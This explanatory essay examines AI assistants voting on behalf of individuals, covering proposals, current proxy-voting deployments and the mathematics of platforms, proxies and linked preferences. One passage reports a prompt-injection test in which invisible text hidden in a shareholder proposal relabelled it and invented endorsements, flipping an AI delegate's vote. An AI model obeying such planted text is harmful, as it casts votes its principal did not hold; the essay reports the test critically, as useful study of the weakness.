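# AI assistants as voting delegates on issues no one anticipated

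## Voting on many issues, and the proposal to let an AI vote for one person

An AI delegate is an AI assistant that casts or proposes votes on behalf of one person, based on what it has learned about that person's preferences. Its advocates hope it can handle questions the person has never considered. Supporters want to use AI delegates in public elections, company shareholder meetings and online organisations that run on blockchains, largely because voters in all three face more questions than they have time to study.

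The political scientist Andrew Hall uses California as his example in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. By his count, the November 2024 ballot had ten statewide propositions, each with arguments, rebuttals and a fiscal analysis, and the official voter guide was 128 pages long. Votes on state legislators, judges, school boards, water districts and local measures came below the propositions. Most voters Hall knows research the top of the ballot carefully, skim a few propositions, and then guess or leave the rest blank.

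Shareholders have the same problem. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports hundreds of shareholder proposals every year, and no small investor owns enough stock to make the paperwork worth an evening. In the United States, individual investors vote at a rate of about 30%, compared with about 77% for institutions, according to *SEC Puts Proxy Voting in Self-Driving Mode* (Hunter, 2026).

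Voters may well face more decisions in future. David Altman argues in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026) that generative AI will make citizen-initiated votes cheaper and more frequent by automating the drafting of laws and the mobilising of supporters. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders would welcome more frequent votes. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), they imagine more frequent ballots with hundreds of items once assistants make it easier to decide. Assistants that help overloaded voters could therefore also be the reason those voters are given more to decide.

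An assistant's principal is the person whose preferences it is meant to represent. An issue is one question put to a vote, usually with the answers yes and no. A platform is a fixed set of positions, one per issue, offered to many voters as a package, such as a party manifesto. A preference profile is a stored record of one principal's positions, priorities and reasons. The reasons matter because a list of positions covers only the issues on it. If the profile notes that the principal opposed a sales tax "because it falls hardest on the poor", the assistant can apply that reason to a parking charge. An issue is unforeseen if the profile records no position on it and nobody had it in mind when the profile was made.

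### How much the assistant decides

"Letting an AI vote for you" covers several arrangements, and they differ in who makes the final decision.

In the most limited form of delegation, the assistant only advises. It summarises a measure, sets out the arguments and perhaps suggests how someone with the principal's values would vote, but the principal fills in the ballot herself. Many people already use AI this way. Hall and his colleagues Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer estimate that one in five Americans ask ChatGPT for political advice.

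At the next level of delegation, the assistant proposes a vote and the principal confirms or changes it before it counts. How much control she keeps depends largely on what happens to a proposal she never opens. She is still the voter if silence means abstention, but if it means consent, the assistant votes alone for everyone who doesn't check. Shareholders who ignore most of their ballots today are unlikely to read every message from an assistant.

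The assistant could also vote without prior approval. Fulay and colleagues envision this arrangement for investors. After each decision, the investor would receive a notice explaining the reasoning and could correct the assistant's picture of her views. The correction would improve the next vote, but it could change the one already cast only if the notice arrived while the poll was still open.

### Three kinds of unforeseen issue

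Suppose a principal has voted for every library bond in her county, and the next ballot has another one. This is a new instance of a familiar question, with a different amount and date. A rule such as "support library bonds below a certain sum" would answer it nearly as well as an AI would.

An issue that combines familiar considerations in a new way is harder for an AI delegate. Fulay and colleagues describe an investor who generally supports climate proposals but makes exceptions for industries in which she works or has money. A climate proposal at a company that supplies her employer involves both preferences. Her profile may record both accurately but not how much of one she would give up for the other.

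Hall built a voting delegate for himself with Claude Opus 4.5, a model from Anthropic. He and the model first worked out a statement of his views on corporate governance, including that he likes transparency and dislikes proposals that put ideology in place of evidence. He then gave it a shareholder proposal asking Microsoft to report on human rights risks in its AI systems. Two of his stated preferences conflicted here, because a report increases transparency but Hall regards the human rights framing as ideological. The delegate recommended voting no, and Hall recognised its reasons as his own. This result is encouraging, but it is only one case, and Hall judged the answer himself after seeing it.

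Hall then hid a message in the proposal, in characters that a human reader cannot see, which described it as a straightforward transparency request backed by large investors. The delegate switched its vote to yes. The message worked by relabelling a mixed question as a familiar one, on which the profile had a ready answer, and by adding invented endorsements. Hall concluded that such systems should serve as one adviser among several and should not vote unsupervised.

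The remaining kind of issue raises considerations the principal has never weighed. Schneier and Sanders raise the idea of AI representatives that would speak for animals or future generations in the legislative process. If that proposal were on a ballot, most principals would have no recorded view on how much say people not yet born should have, and many would have no view at all. An assistant could still produce an answer, but it may not be predicting any view the principal holds. It then matters whether the assistant's job is to vote as the principal would vote now (the delegate role) or as it judges best for her (the trustee role).

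Whether an issue is familiar or new depends on the person the assistant votes for as much as on the text of the measure. A water-rights proposition may be the fifth of its type for a farmer but raise entirely new considerations for someone who moved to the state last year. An assistant therefore has to compare the ballot with the person's profile to sort issues, and it can get this comparison wrong, as Hall's assistant did.

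### Who has proposed AI delegates, and for which votes

Schneier published an early version of the proposal, developed with the AI researcher Tantum Collins, in *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* in December 2023. In information theory, a lossy channel loses some of the information sent through it. Schneier wrote that ballots are lossy because a voter with many nuanced opinions has to reduce them to a choice between two candidates, or at best four or five. He imagined a pocket device, informed by its owner's views, that "continually votes in your name" on issues large and small, though he called the idea science fiction.

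By October 2025, Schneier and Sanders thought it was quickly becoming technically feasible for an AI to vote on a person's behalf. For public ballots, they still mostly propose an assistant that helps the voter decide. It would learn her positions, ask when it cannot tell what she wants, and supply background. They suggest "far more speculatively" that she could authorise it to cast her vote and, beyond that, that millions of personal proxies could debate and vote in a legislature. They acknowledge that the assistant might misread the voter, lean towards the views of the company that built it, or be hacked. Their deepest worry is that, because people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, a public that hands those activities to software may end up with fewer preferences worth representing.

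Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed that AI agents vote on behalf of members of decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), who hold digital tokens and vote with them, often on how to spend a common fund. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* dates the proposal to February 2026 and describes it as a plan for personal "AI Stewards", trained on each user's past actions, that would automate voting. Buterin wanted to counter apathy and reduce dependence on large token holders, and he included a rule for when the agent should consult its user. BeTrueCore is promoting a rival design, in which humans keep voting under cryptographic protection, but it agrees with him that turnout is low and power is concentrated.

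The most worked-out scheme is the one for shareholders. Many people own stock through mutual funds, and the fund's manager votes the shares with little knowledge of what those people want. Fulay and colleagues, who include the political theorist Hélène Landemore, would give each investor an AI representative. In their notation $x_i$ stands for the preferences of investor $i$, and $p_k$ for a proposal at company $k$. The representative estimates

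$$P(y_{ik} = 1 \mid x_i, p_k),$$

the probability that this investor would support this proposal. The fund weights each estimate by $v_i$, the investor's share of the fund's money, and adds them up. It can then split its votes in proportion to the total or cast them all with the majority.

The scheme doesn't specify whether to round each estimate to yes or no before adding them up, and this choice can decide the vote. Suppose three investors own 45%, 35% and 20% of a fund, and their representatives estimate their chances of supporting a proposal at 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. Without rounding, total support is 0.405 + 0.14 + 0.04, or 58.5%, so a fund that follows the majority votes yes. With rounding, the same estimates give only 45% support, because only the largest investor counts as a yes, and the fund votes no.

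Landemore also helped develop a competing remedy, the investor assembly, in which about 150 randomly chosen shareholders would deliberate and write guidelines for fund managers. Fulay and colleagues treat AI representatives as a prelude or complement to such assemblies, because no one has shown that software that adds up investors' separate views can reproduce what they would conclude after talking to one another. Their paper is a proposal; they call for pilots with asset managers but report none of their own.

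Hall discusses all of these settings, from ballot initiatives and shareholder votes to DAOs, as well as union elections and homeowners' associations. His attraction to the idea is understandable because an assistant would give the hundredth proposition the same attention as the first.

### What is in use in late 2026

The largest deployment is Proxy IQ, an internal platform at JPMorgan's asset-management unit. Big investors have long relied on proxy advisers, firms that recommend how to vote at company meetings. Two of them, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, dominate the business. JPMorgan cut ties with them in January 2026. The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares*, a Bloomberg report, says that Proxy IQ manages votes and analyses data on more than 3,000 annual company meetings. The Daily Upside's *J.P. Morgan Asset Management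 Votes with Its Feet on Proxy Advisors* quotes an internal memo in which the company claims to be the first major investment firm to drop external advisers entirely from its US voting. A company spokesperson said the transition would be complete in the first quarter of the year, according to Banking Dive.

Hall overstates the AI's role in writing that it votes for $7 trillion in assets. That sum is roughly everything the unit manages, while Proxy IQ deals with US company votes. The AI also gives recommendations to portfolio managers, according to the Wall Street Journal passage reproduced in Cooley's *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*, so it serves as an adviser to an institution. None of these reports mentions any input from the people whose money JPMorgan invests. Torrenzano's commentary *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow* (2026) suggests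 that the bank may be installing itself as a new gatekeeper. Wells Fargo has also decided to use AI to guide its proxy voting, according to the EIN Presswire press release *Five Ways AI Could Transform Coming Proxy Seasons*, and there too the user is the institution.

There is less evidence that personal AI delegates are being built at NEAR, a blockchain with its own token, than its reputation suggests. Token holders vote through a body named House of Stake, and one of its working groups reported that a member was studying the voting software to build an assistant. House of Stake listed the assistant's potential abilities, from summarising proposals with recommendations to "voting autonomously". Such an assistant would be a delegate for individuals. House of Stake also has a research partnership with Stanford's OpenLab on AI in the governance of decentralised organisations. But the "AI President"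 that Rettig (2025) announced in *H-AI-L to the Chief* would govern NEAR, and an agent of that kind acts for the whole organisation rather than for any particular member.

The plan that House of Stake published for April to December 2026 does not mention AI delegates. It covers the treasury, a faster process for proposals, and a pause in the formal role of endorsed human delegates. The pause followed low uptake of delegation. Of the 425 addresses that had locked tokens to gain voting power, only 139 had delegated that power, 56 of them to an endorsed delegate. These figures cover only holders who had locked their tokens, and an AI delegate would be for those who had not, so they may not reflect a general lack of interest in delegation.

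Individual investors have some ways to delegate their votes, but the choices are fixed. Large fund companies let them choose from a menu of voting policies, such as standard governance, environmental and social, or faith-based. Each policy is a platform in the sense above. Fulay and colleagues report that only 2% of eligible investors opted in to Vanguard's pilot.

Companies can also offer shareholders a standing instruction to vote with the board at every meeting. The staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, cleared the first such programme for Exxon Mobil in September 2025. Hunter reports that a year later the staff cleared one for Tesla, on terms that cover any company running its programme the same way, although the programmes saw little use in the 2026 season. An instruction to follow the board covers every issue, including those nobody foresaw,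 but it ignores the investor's own views. The activist investor James McRitchie wanted instructions built around investors' priorities, such as climate protection or limits on executive pay. In guidance of October 8, 2026, the SEC staff replied that companies need not offer alternative instructions. With certain caveats, a programme may let shareholders follow a third party's recommendations, and a personal AI delegate might conceivably qualify as that third party if a company chose to allow it.

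## Why a fixed platform cannot cover every combination of positions

One yes-or-no issue allows two positions. A second issue doubles that to four, a third to eight, and $n$ issues allow $2^n$ combinations. The ten statewide propositions on California's November 2024 ballot allowed 1,024 different sets of answers, leaving aside blanks. Twenty issues allow just over a million combinations, and forty allow about 1.1 trillion, which is more than a hundred for every person alive.

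No party or fund company could publish a platform for every combination of positions, but that may not be necessary, because many voters would settle for a platform that matched their views on most issues. The number of platforms needed then depends on how much disagreement voters will tolerate.

### How many platforms would be enough

*Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4* (Florath, 2026) describes a football-pool problem that has the same structure as the problem of covering voters' views with fixed platforms. A bettor predicts the results of several matches and wins a prize if at most one prediction is wrong. The problem is to find how many tickets the bettor must buy to guarantee a prize, whatever the results. The matches correspond to issues, the tickets to platforms, and the results to a voter's views. Mathematicians call a set of tickets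 that always wins a covering code.

Suppose a voter accepts any platform that differs from her views on at most $r$ of the $n$ issues. To find how many combinations of views one platform can satisfy, start with the combination that matches it exactly. Another $n$ combinations differ from it on one issue. In general, a combination that differs on exactly $i$ issues comes from choosing which $i$ answers to reverse, and there are $\binom{n}{i}$ ways to choose them. One platform therefore satisfies

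$$V(n,r) = \sum_{i=0}^{r} \binom{n}{i}$$

combinations, whatever positions it contains. If there are $N$ platforms, together they satisfy at most $N \times V(n,r)$ combinations, and fewer if some combinations fall within reach of two platforms. Covering all $2^n$ combinations therefore takes

$$N \geq \frac{2^n}{\sum_{i=0}^{r} \binom{n}{i}},$$

rounded up to a whole number, the form in which *New upper and lower bounds on covering codes K_q(n,R)* (2026) gives it. Florath has proved the inequality in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

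Take a voter who wants 80% agreement. On ten issues she tolerates two differences, so one platform satisfies 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 of the 1,024 combinations. Dividing 1,024 by 56 gives 18.3, and so at least 19 platforms are necessary. The same sum for longer ballots gives these figures:

| Issues | Possible combinations | Differences allowed | Combinations one platform satisfies | Minimum number of platforms |
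|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 | 56 | 19 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 4 | 6,196 | 170 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 8 | 100,146,724 | 10,980 |

Every row requires 80% agreement, yet the share of combinations that one platform satisfies falls from about 5.5% to 0.6% and then to 0.009%. Eight heads in ten coin tosses is unusual, but 80 in 100 almost never happens, because the share of heads tends to be closer to half in longer runs. Likewise, most combinations agree with any given platform on about half the issues, and 80% agreement becomes rarer as the number of issues grows. Covering every combination of positions on 100 issues would take at least about 1.8 billion platforms.

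These are lower limits, and the true requirement is usually higher because platforms overlap in the combinations they satisfy. On five issues, 80% agreement allows one difference, so each platform satisfies six of the 32 combinations. Dividing 32 by six and rounding up gives a minimum of six platforms, but the exact number is seven, which Florath's software certifies. On ten issues with three differences allowed, the same calculation gives six, but the exact number is 12, according to *Tables for Bounds on Covering Codes*, a record of the best known results kept at SZTAKI, a Hungarian research institute. For most larger cases, nobody knows the exact number. With 14 issues and two differences allowed, it is between 159 and 248, according to SZTAKI's log, which runs to 2011.

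The counting bound still gives a fair estimate of how many platforms are needed. *Constructions of Covering Sequences and Arrays* (2025) cites a proof that some covering code comes within a factor of roughly $e\,r \log r$ of the bound, where $r$ is the number of differences allowed. For 40 issues and eight differences that factor is about 45, which suggests that around half a million well-chosen platforms would be enough. The proof concerns large cases, and because it uses probability, it doesn't identify the platforms. A few cases meet the bound exactly. For example, seven issues with one difference allowed need exactly 16 platforms, each satisfying eight combinations that no other platform satisfies.

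More platforms are needed when issues have more than two options. With three options on each of six issues, there are 729 combinations, and it could take 71 to 73 platforms to give every voter one that differs from their positions on at most one issue. The lower figure is in SZTAKI's log, and the upper one comes from a published list of 73 that Florath's software checked.

### Two opposite platforms and agreement on half the issues

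If a platform only has to match a voter on half the issues, two platforms are enough to cover every possible voter, however many issues there are. The first can be any platform, and the second takes the opposite position on every issue. A voter who agrees with the first on $a$ of the $n$ issues agrees with the second on the other $n - a$, and the larger of these two numbers is at least $n/2$. One platform is not enough, because some possible voter disagrees with it on everything.

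The number of platforms needed rises quickly with the number of agreements required. On ten issues, two platforms guarantee five agreements, but guaranteeing seven takes 12 platforms and guaranteeing eight takes at least 19. On 40 issues, two platforms guarantee agreement on half, but guaranteeing 80% takes at least 10,980.

Half is a poor standard, though, because the guarantee would hold even if someone wrote the first platform by tossing coins. If all combinations were equally common, the average voter on a 40-issue ballot would agree with the better of the two platforms on about 22.5 issues, or 56%, barely more than the 20 she could expect from a random ballot.

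The guarantee also depends on complete opposition between the two platforms, and real parties share some positions. Suppose two parties agree on ten of the 40 issues and oppose each other on the remaining 30. A voter who rejects all ten shared positions can be sure of agreement on only 15 issues, or 37.5%. And counting agreements treats every issue as equally important. She may get her way on 20 questions she hardly cares about and lose on the 20 that brought her to the polls. (The count also assumes separable preferences, so that what she wants on one issue doesn't depend on the outcome of another.)

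### When opinions come in bundles

The main objection to this argument is that the large numbers above include combinations of positions that nobody holds. Platforms only have to cover the combinations that voters do hold. People who favour higher taxes on the rich also tend to favour more public spending, and when opinions are correlated in this way, voters hold only a small part of the 1.1 trillion combinations.

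The objection would be decisive if a single left-right scale explained every voter's positions. Suppose 40 issues are worded so that yes is always the left-wing answer, and are ordered from the mildest to the most radical. Every voter then says yes up to some point on the list and no after it, which leaves only 41 combinations. Two voters whose switching points are five places apart differ on exactly five issues. Since 80% agreement allows eight differences, a platform satisfies everyone whose switching point is within eight places of its own. That covers up to 17 combinations, so three platforms are enough for all voters, and political parties can supply that many.

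Real voters are less tidy, and quite small departures from the pattern matter. Suppose instead that each voter belongs to one of two parties with opposite platforms, and that on each of 40 issues she takes her party's side with a fixed probability, independently of the other issues. The share of voters who reach 80% agreement with their own party depends heavily on that probability:

| Chance that she sides with her party on one issue | Share of voters who agree with their party on at least 32 of 40 issues |
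|---|---|
| 90% | 98% |
| 80% | 59% |
| 70% | 11% |

At 90% agreement between voters and their parties, the objection holds, because two platforms serve nearly everybody. At 80%, two platforms fail four voters in ten. A third or fourth platform would help few of these voters, because they disagree with their parties on different issues. There are about 848 million ways to disagree with a party on exactly ten of the 40 issues.

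Treating departures as independent is a simplification. If half the voters sided with their party 90% of the time and the other half 70%, the average would still be 80%, but about 55% of voters would be well served, almost all of them in the loyal half.

To find out which row describes a real electorate, someone has to measure how often party or ideology gives the right answer for one voter on one issue. A strong overall relationship between party and ideology is not enough. A voter who sides with her party on 28 of 40 issues would sit clearly on its side of any scale that averaged her answers, yet her party would predict her position on four fewer issues than the 80% standard requires. Results on national controversies may also be a poor guide to the rest of the ballot. Parties take well-known positions on income tax and abortion, but a water district election or a shareholder proposal may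 have no party line to follow. A left-right score would also have hidden the conflict between Hall's preferences on the Microsoft proposal.

Even where one scale explains everything, someone still has to place the platforms in the right spots on it. *Representative Proxy Voting* (Anshelevich, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2020) studies voters who pass their votes to the nearest of several proxies. The general setting is a metric space, which is any set of points with a consistent notion of distance between them, but the results concern the simplest case, a line. Candidates, which may be policies or ways of dividing a budget, sit between 0 and 1, with the two most extreme at the ends. Each voter prefers candidates closer to her, and each proxy votes for the candidate closest to it.

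An arrangement of proxies is $\theta$-representative if, wherever a voter is on the line, her proxy votes for a candidate within distance $\theta$ of her favourite. If proxies must stand at the positions of candidates, $2\lfloor 1/\theta \rfloor$ of them always suffice, or $2(1/\theta - 1)$ when $1/\theta$ is a whole number, and some sets of candidates require that many. If proxies can stand anywhere, $\tfrac{3}{2}\lceil 1/\theta \rceil$ always suffice, and some sets of candidates require at least $\lceil 1/\theta \rceil$. To keep the error within a tenth of the line for every set of candidates therefore takes 18 proxies if they must stand at candidates' positions, and between 10 and 15 if they can stand anywhere.

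These numbers are far more encouraging than the covering bound because they don't depend on how many voters there are or where they stand. Under voting rules that elect a candidate who beats each rival head to head, the winner with proxies is also within $\theta$ of the winner without them.

Whoever places the proxies must already know the candidates. When two neighbouring candidates are more than $\theta$ apart, a voter just to the left of their midpoint prefers one, and a voter just to the right prefers the other. If both voters share a proxy, at least one of them gets a vote more than $\theta$ from her favourite, whichever candidate the proxy chooses. The boundary between the voters served by one proxy and those served by the next must therefore fall exactly on that midpoint. Anshelevich and colleagues show that evenly spaced proxies fail this test for some sets of candidates. The same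 reasoning rules out any finite list of proxies fixed in advance, because some set of candidates will have such a midpoint that isn't on a boundary. A few platforms can represent an unknown electorate on a line, but only when the options are known. Anshelevich and colleagues leave spaces with more than one dimension as an open problem.

### Shared proxies when voters don't know their own views

The discussion so far has assumed that every voter has a view on every issue. *On the Potential and Limitations of Proxy Voting* (Amanatidis, Filos-Ratsikas et al., 2023) drops that assumption. Its motivating example is Project Catalyst, through which members of the Cardano blockchain allocate treasury funds. Each round receives more proposals than any member could study.

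In their model, each voter has a true preference for or against every proposal but has worked out only some of them. The ones she knows are her revealed preferences; the rest stay hidden even from her. Each proxy publishes a complete ballot, and the voter compares it with her revealed preferences alone. If she holds $m_i$ views, she delegates when the two differ on at most

$$\left\lfloor \frac{m_i - k}{2} \right\rfloor$$

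of them, where $k$ measures her reluctance. With ten views and $k = 0$, she accepts five disagreements, which is a 50% threshold. With $k = 6$ she accepts two, which is 80%. Voters who find no acceptable proxy vote directly, and only on the proposals they have a view about. The single proposal with the most approvals wins.

The loss factor is the true support of the best proposal on the list divided by the true support of the winner, so 1 is perfect and a result close to 1 is good. Amanatidis and colleagues make the proxies' task as easy as they can. The proxies know everyone's hidden preferences, have no interests of their own and coordinate with one another, and ties go to the proposal with more true support. If proxies fail under these conditions, proxies who know less or have their own interests will fail too.

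Their Proposition 1 shows how badly a popular proxy can do. In an example with 100 voters, a 50% threshold and four proposals, nobody has yet formed a view on Proposal 1, though everyone would approve it on reflection.

| True preferences | Proposal 1 (hidden) | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 | Proposal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Voters 2 to 100 | yes | no | yes | yes |

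A proxy publishes a ballot approving all four proposals. Voters 2 to 100 compare it with their three known views, find two matches and delegate. Voter 1 finds only one match and votes directly for Proposal 2. The proxy casts 99 votes for every proposal, and Voter 1's vote brings Proposal 2 to 100. Proposal 2 wins, although 99 of the 100 voters oppose it and knew they did before they delegated. With $n$ voters, the loss factor is $n$.

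Delegation alone caused the bad result. If everyone had voted directly, Proposals 3 and 4 would have tied with 99 votes each, and either would have been a good choice. The 99 voters accepted a proxy who agreed with them on two issues out of three, and the third issue decided the election.

Adding a second proxy that approves Proposal 1 and rejects everything else corrects the outcome. Voter 1 agrees with this proxy on Proposals 3 and 4, so she now delegates too.

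| Approvals counted | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 | Proposal 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True support | 100 | 1 | 99 | 99 |
| Everyone votes directly | 0 | 1 | 99 | 99 |
| One proxy, who approves everything | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| Two proxies | 100 | 99 | 99 | 99 |

In the 2024 conference version of the paper, Amanatidis and colleagues prove that two proxies can always elect the best proposal at a 50% threshold. At least when no voter has a view on that proposal, the two opposite platforms described earlier are enough. One proxy approves everything and the other approves only the best proposal, so they disagree on every other proposal. Each voter therefore agrees with one of them on at least half her known views, and everybody delegates. Both proxies approve the best proposal, so it gets every vote.

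The two proxies elect the right winner because it is known in advance, and they ignore the rest of everyone's ballot. As a result, Proposal 2 gets 99 approvals even though only one voter supports it. That does no harm in an election with a single winner, but if every proposal with a majority passed, as on a California ballot, Proposal 2 would become law.

If voters delegate only to a proxy that matches more than half of their known views, the winning proposal under a single proxy can fall short of the most popular one by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of voters. Amanatidis and colleagues prove this with a construction that, for 100 voters, uses 101 proposals. All the voters would approve the last proposal, but none has yet formed a view on it. The other 100 proposals are split into 50 pairs, and each pair is assigned two voters, who have views only on those two proposals.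 One voter approves both, and the other approves the first and rejects the second. Since each voter has only two known views, the proxy must match both to win that voter's delegation, so it can attract at most one voter from each pair. To do so, it must approve the first proposal in the pair. The other voter votes for that proposal directly, so it finishes at least one vote ahead of the universally popular proposal, which can get votes only through the proxy. The winner therefore has two true supporters instead of 100. With $n$ voters, the most popular proposal has $n/2$ times as many true supporters as the winner, whatever ballot the proxy publishes.

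More proxies help, but the number needed grows exponentially with voters' reluctance. If all voters have views on the same proposals, $2^{k+1}$ proxies are enough to elect the best proposal, or one proxy per voter if that is fewer. Suppose everyone has views on the same ten proposals and tolerates two disagreements, which corresponds to $k = 5$. There are 32 combinations of answers to the first five proposals. Publishing each combination twice, once with yes to the remaining five and once with no, gives 64 ballots. Every voter finds her exact answers to the first five, and one of the two versions matches at least three of her other five answers. The true minimum for ten issues at 80% agreement lies between 19 and 64. For 40 issues with eight disagreements allowed, the same method produces nearly 17 million ballots.

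Amanatidis and colleagues tested their model on real people's preferences using MovieLens, a collection of film ratings by more than 160,000 users. They treated films as proposals and estimated each user's opinion of unseen films from that user's ratings of similar ones. They also added a film that nobody had rated and everybody would like, because without it direct voting already produced good results. Even so, the loss factors they plotted stayed below 2, far from the linear growth of the worst case, and generally fell as the number of proxies rose towards 30.

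This gives limited support to the view that correlated tastes reduce the problem. The researchers filled in missing opinions by assuming that people like films similar to those they already like, so part of the correlation came from their method. Findings about taste in films may also not apply to votes on taxes. And the test measured whether the group elected a popular film, which can happen even when a proxy misrepresents many of its voters on everything else.

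### From shared platforms to personal profiles

Both the covering bound and the failures of a single proxy arise because many people have to share one list of positions, which won't match all of them. Voters who each have their own AI delegate don't have to share a list. A preference profile that records a voter's answers to 40 issues matches her on all 40, so nobody has to find 10,980 platforms or settle for one that matches her on only half the issues. Software makes it practical to give every voter a delegate, which was never practical with human representatives.

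But a personal profile is still a fixed list. If each of the 100 voters had a delegate with a record of every view she holds and an instruction to vote on nothing else, Proposal 1 would get no votes, just as it did under direct voting, even though all 100 voters would approve it. In their proof that one proxy per voter is enough, Amanatidis and colleagues give each proxy its voter's complete preferences, including the hidden ones. The proxies succeed because those preferences include her answers to questions she has never considered.

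A delegate has to work out how its principal would vote on issues she never addressed. Each yes-or-no issue doubles the number of ways to complete her ballot, so ten leave 1,024. Her recorded answers help only if they make some of these completions more likely than others. If opinions on different issues were unrelated, a perfect record of 40 answers would not help predict the 41st. If party settled every answer, a party platform would serve her about as well as a personal delegate. The case for an AI delegate therefore depends on whether her positions and reasons help predict her view of a new issue better than her party label alone.

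## Preferences that link one issue to another

A list of yes and no answers can be incomplete even if it covers every issue on the ballot. Suppose a city votes on a new stadium and a rail line to the stadium site on the same day. One voter wants the rail line in any case, but she wants the stadium only if the city also builds the line, because otherwise match-day traffic would fill her street. If her profile records a yes to the stadium, it will be wrong when the rail line fails, and if it records a no, it will be wrong when the line passes.

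Her AI delegate still has to mark the ballot before anyone knows the result on the rail line. Suppose the four outcomes have these values for her:

| Outcome | Value to the voter |
|---|---|
| Stadium and rail line | 10 |
| Rail line only | 6 |
| Neither | 5 |
| Stadium only | 0 |

If the rail line passes, adding the stadium raises her outcome from 6 to 10. If the line fails, the stadium lowers it from 5 to 0. With $p$ as the chance that the line passes, a yes vote on the stadium makes sense if $4p > 5(1-p)$, which means $p$ is above about 56%. The delegate therefore needs to forecast how other people will vote, as well as know its principal.

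Ahn and Oliveros (2010), in *Combinatorial Voting*, call this the political exposure problem. They add that a vote matters only if it decides the result, so for her vote on the stadium, $p$ should be the chance that the rail line passes given a tie on the stadium. If the stadium was well ahead in the polls, a tie would suggest that voters were less keen on building than the polls implied, which would make the rail line less likely to pass too.

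### Recording conditional answers

Preferences are separable, as the earlier counts of platforms assumed, if each issue is independent of all the others. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011), in *CP-nets*, give a formal test. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be two answers to one issue, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be any two sets of answers to all the others. The issue is preferentially independent of the rest if

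$$x_1 y_1 \succeq x_2 y_1 \quad \text{if and only if} \quad x_1 y_2 \succeq x_2 y_2,$$

where $\succeq$ means "is at least as good as". The voter's view of the stadium fails this test, because she prefers having it with the rail line and prefers not having it without. Her view of the rail line passes, since she wants it either way. The dependence runs in only one direction.

In *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes*, Xia, Lang and Ying consider separability an extremely demanding assumption, partly because so few possible rankings satisfy it. Two yes-or-no issues have four outcomes. A voter could rank these in 24 ways, eight of which are separable. With three issues, only 384 of the 40,320 rankings are separable. These counts are weak evidence about real voters, who don't pick rankings at random. Many people probably have unconnected views on a library bond and a sentencing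 law.

A conditional preference network, or CP-net, records the links that do exist. For each issue, the principal names the other issues that affect her answer, which Boutilier and colleagues call its parents. She then gives her preferred answer for every combination of results on the parents, all else being equal. The stadium voter needs three entries:

| Issue | Result on the rail line | Preferred answer |
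|---|---|---|
| Rail line | (no parent) | yes |
| Stadium | passes | yes |
| Stadium | fails | no |

As long as the links between issues don't form a circle, a delegate can work out a voter's favourite package of answers. It starts with the issues on which her preference doesn't depend on any other issue, then looks up her preferred answer to each remaining issue, given the answers it has already chosen. If the city has already settled an issue, the delegate uses the actual result and continues from there.

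In a CP-net, a yes-or-no issue that depends on $k$ others, called its parents, needs a table with $2^k$ rows, one for each combination of the parents' outcomes. With 20 such issues, each depending on at most two others, the CP-net needs at most 20 × 4 = 80 rows, while a full ranking would have to order 1,048,576 outcomes. This advantage disappears if everything depends on everything else, because a single issue with ten parents needs 1,024 rows.

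A CP-net doesn't solve the problem of unforeseen issues, which can change the preferences already in a voter's profile as well as being missing from it. A later proposal to close the voter's street to match-day traffic, for example, would have no entry, and it might also change her answer on the stadium. The delegate would have to notice that the stadium answer it had on record was out of date.

### A winning combination that nobody chose

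A delegate that knows its principal's favourite package can still contribute to a result that nobody wanted. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) describes elections in which the winning combination gets the fewest votes. In its smallest example, three voters cast the ballots YYN, YNY and NYY, where Y means yes and N means no. Each measure passes by two votes to one, so the result is YYY, which nobody chose.

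Perfect delegates would reproduce this result exactly, because each would cast the ballot its principal would have cast.

Whether that matters depends on preferences that the ballots do not record. If the three voters have separable preferences and care equally about each issue, YYY is a reasonable compromise, because each voter gets the answer they want on two of the three issues. YYY would also beat YYN in a direct vote by two to one. Brams and colleagues likewise warn that the paradox does not show that most voters would prefer a different combination. But suppose the measures are three building projects, and every voter wants exactly two because the city can't afford all three. The voters would cast the same ballots, and YYY could be the worst outcome for everyone.

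They also found a real case in the ballots of about 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles County, who faced 28 statewide propositions in 1990. Nobody voted for the combination that won in the county, which is unsurprising because there were about 268 million possible combinations, so over 99% of them were bound to get no votes. A better example is a group of three environmental bond measures on the same ballot. Fewer than 6% of voters chose the winning combination of yes, no and yes, while 26% voted for all three bonds and 25% voted against all three. The ballots alone cannot show whether voters saw the bonds as linked.

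Xia and colleagues give an explicit example of linked preferences, in which five voters decide whether to build a swimming pool and a tennis court. Two voters most want the pool alone, two most want the court alone, and the fifth wants both. The first four rank having both last. If everyone votes for the parts of their favourite package, the pool and the court each pass by three votes to two, and four of the five voters get the result they like least. Lacy and Niou (2000), in *A Problem with Referendums*, show that linked preferences can even lead majorities to an outcome that is worse for every voter than any alternative.

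One remedy is to vote on the issues one at a time and announce each result before the next vote. If the pool comes first, it passes by three to two. The four voters who don't want both then reject the court, and the city builds only the pool, which is everyone's first or second choice. But if the court comes first, the city builds only the court, so whoever sets the order decides which one gets built. Sequential voting can also fail more seriously, as in a three-issue example from Xia and colleagues where it selects an outcome that every voter ranks below four of the others.

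Research shows that sequential voting works much better if the issues can be ordered so that every voter's answer depends only on issues already decided. A voter whose view on the stadium depends on the rail line would be content if the rail vote came first. But another resident might want the rail line only if the stadium goes ahead, and no order would suit them both.

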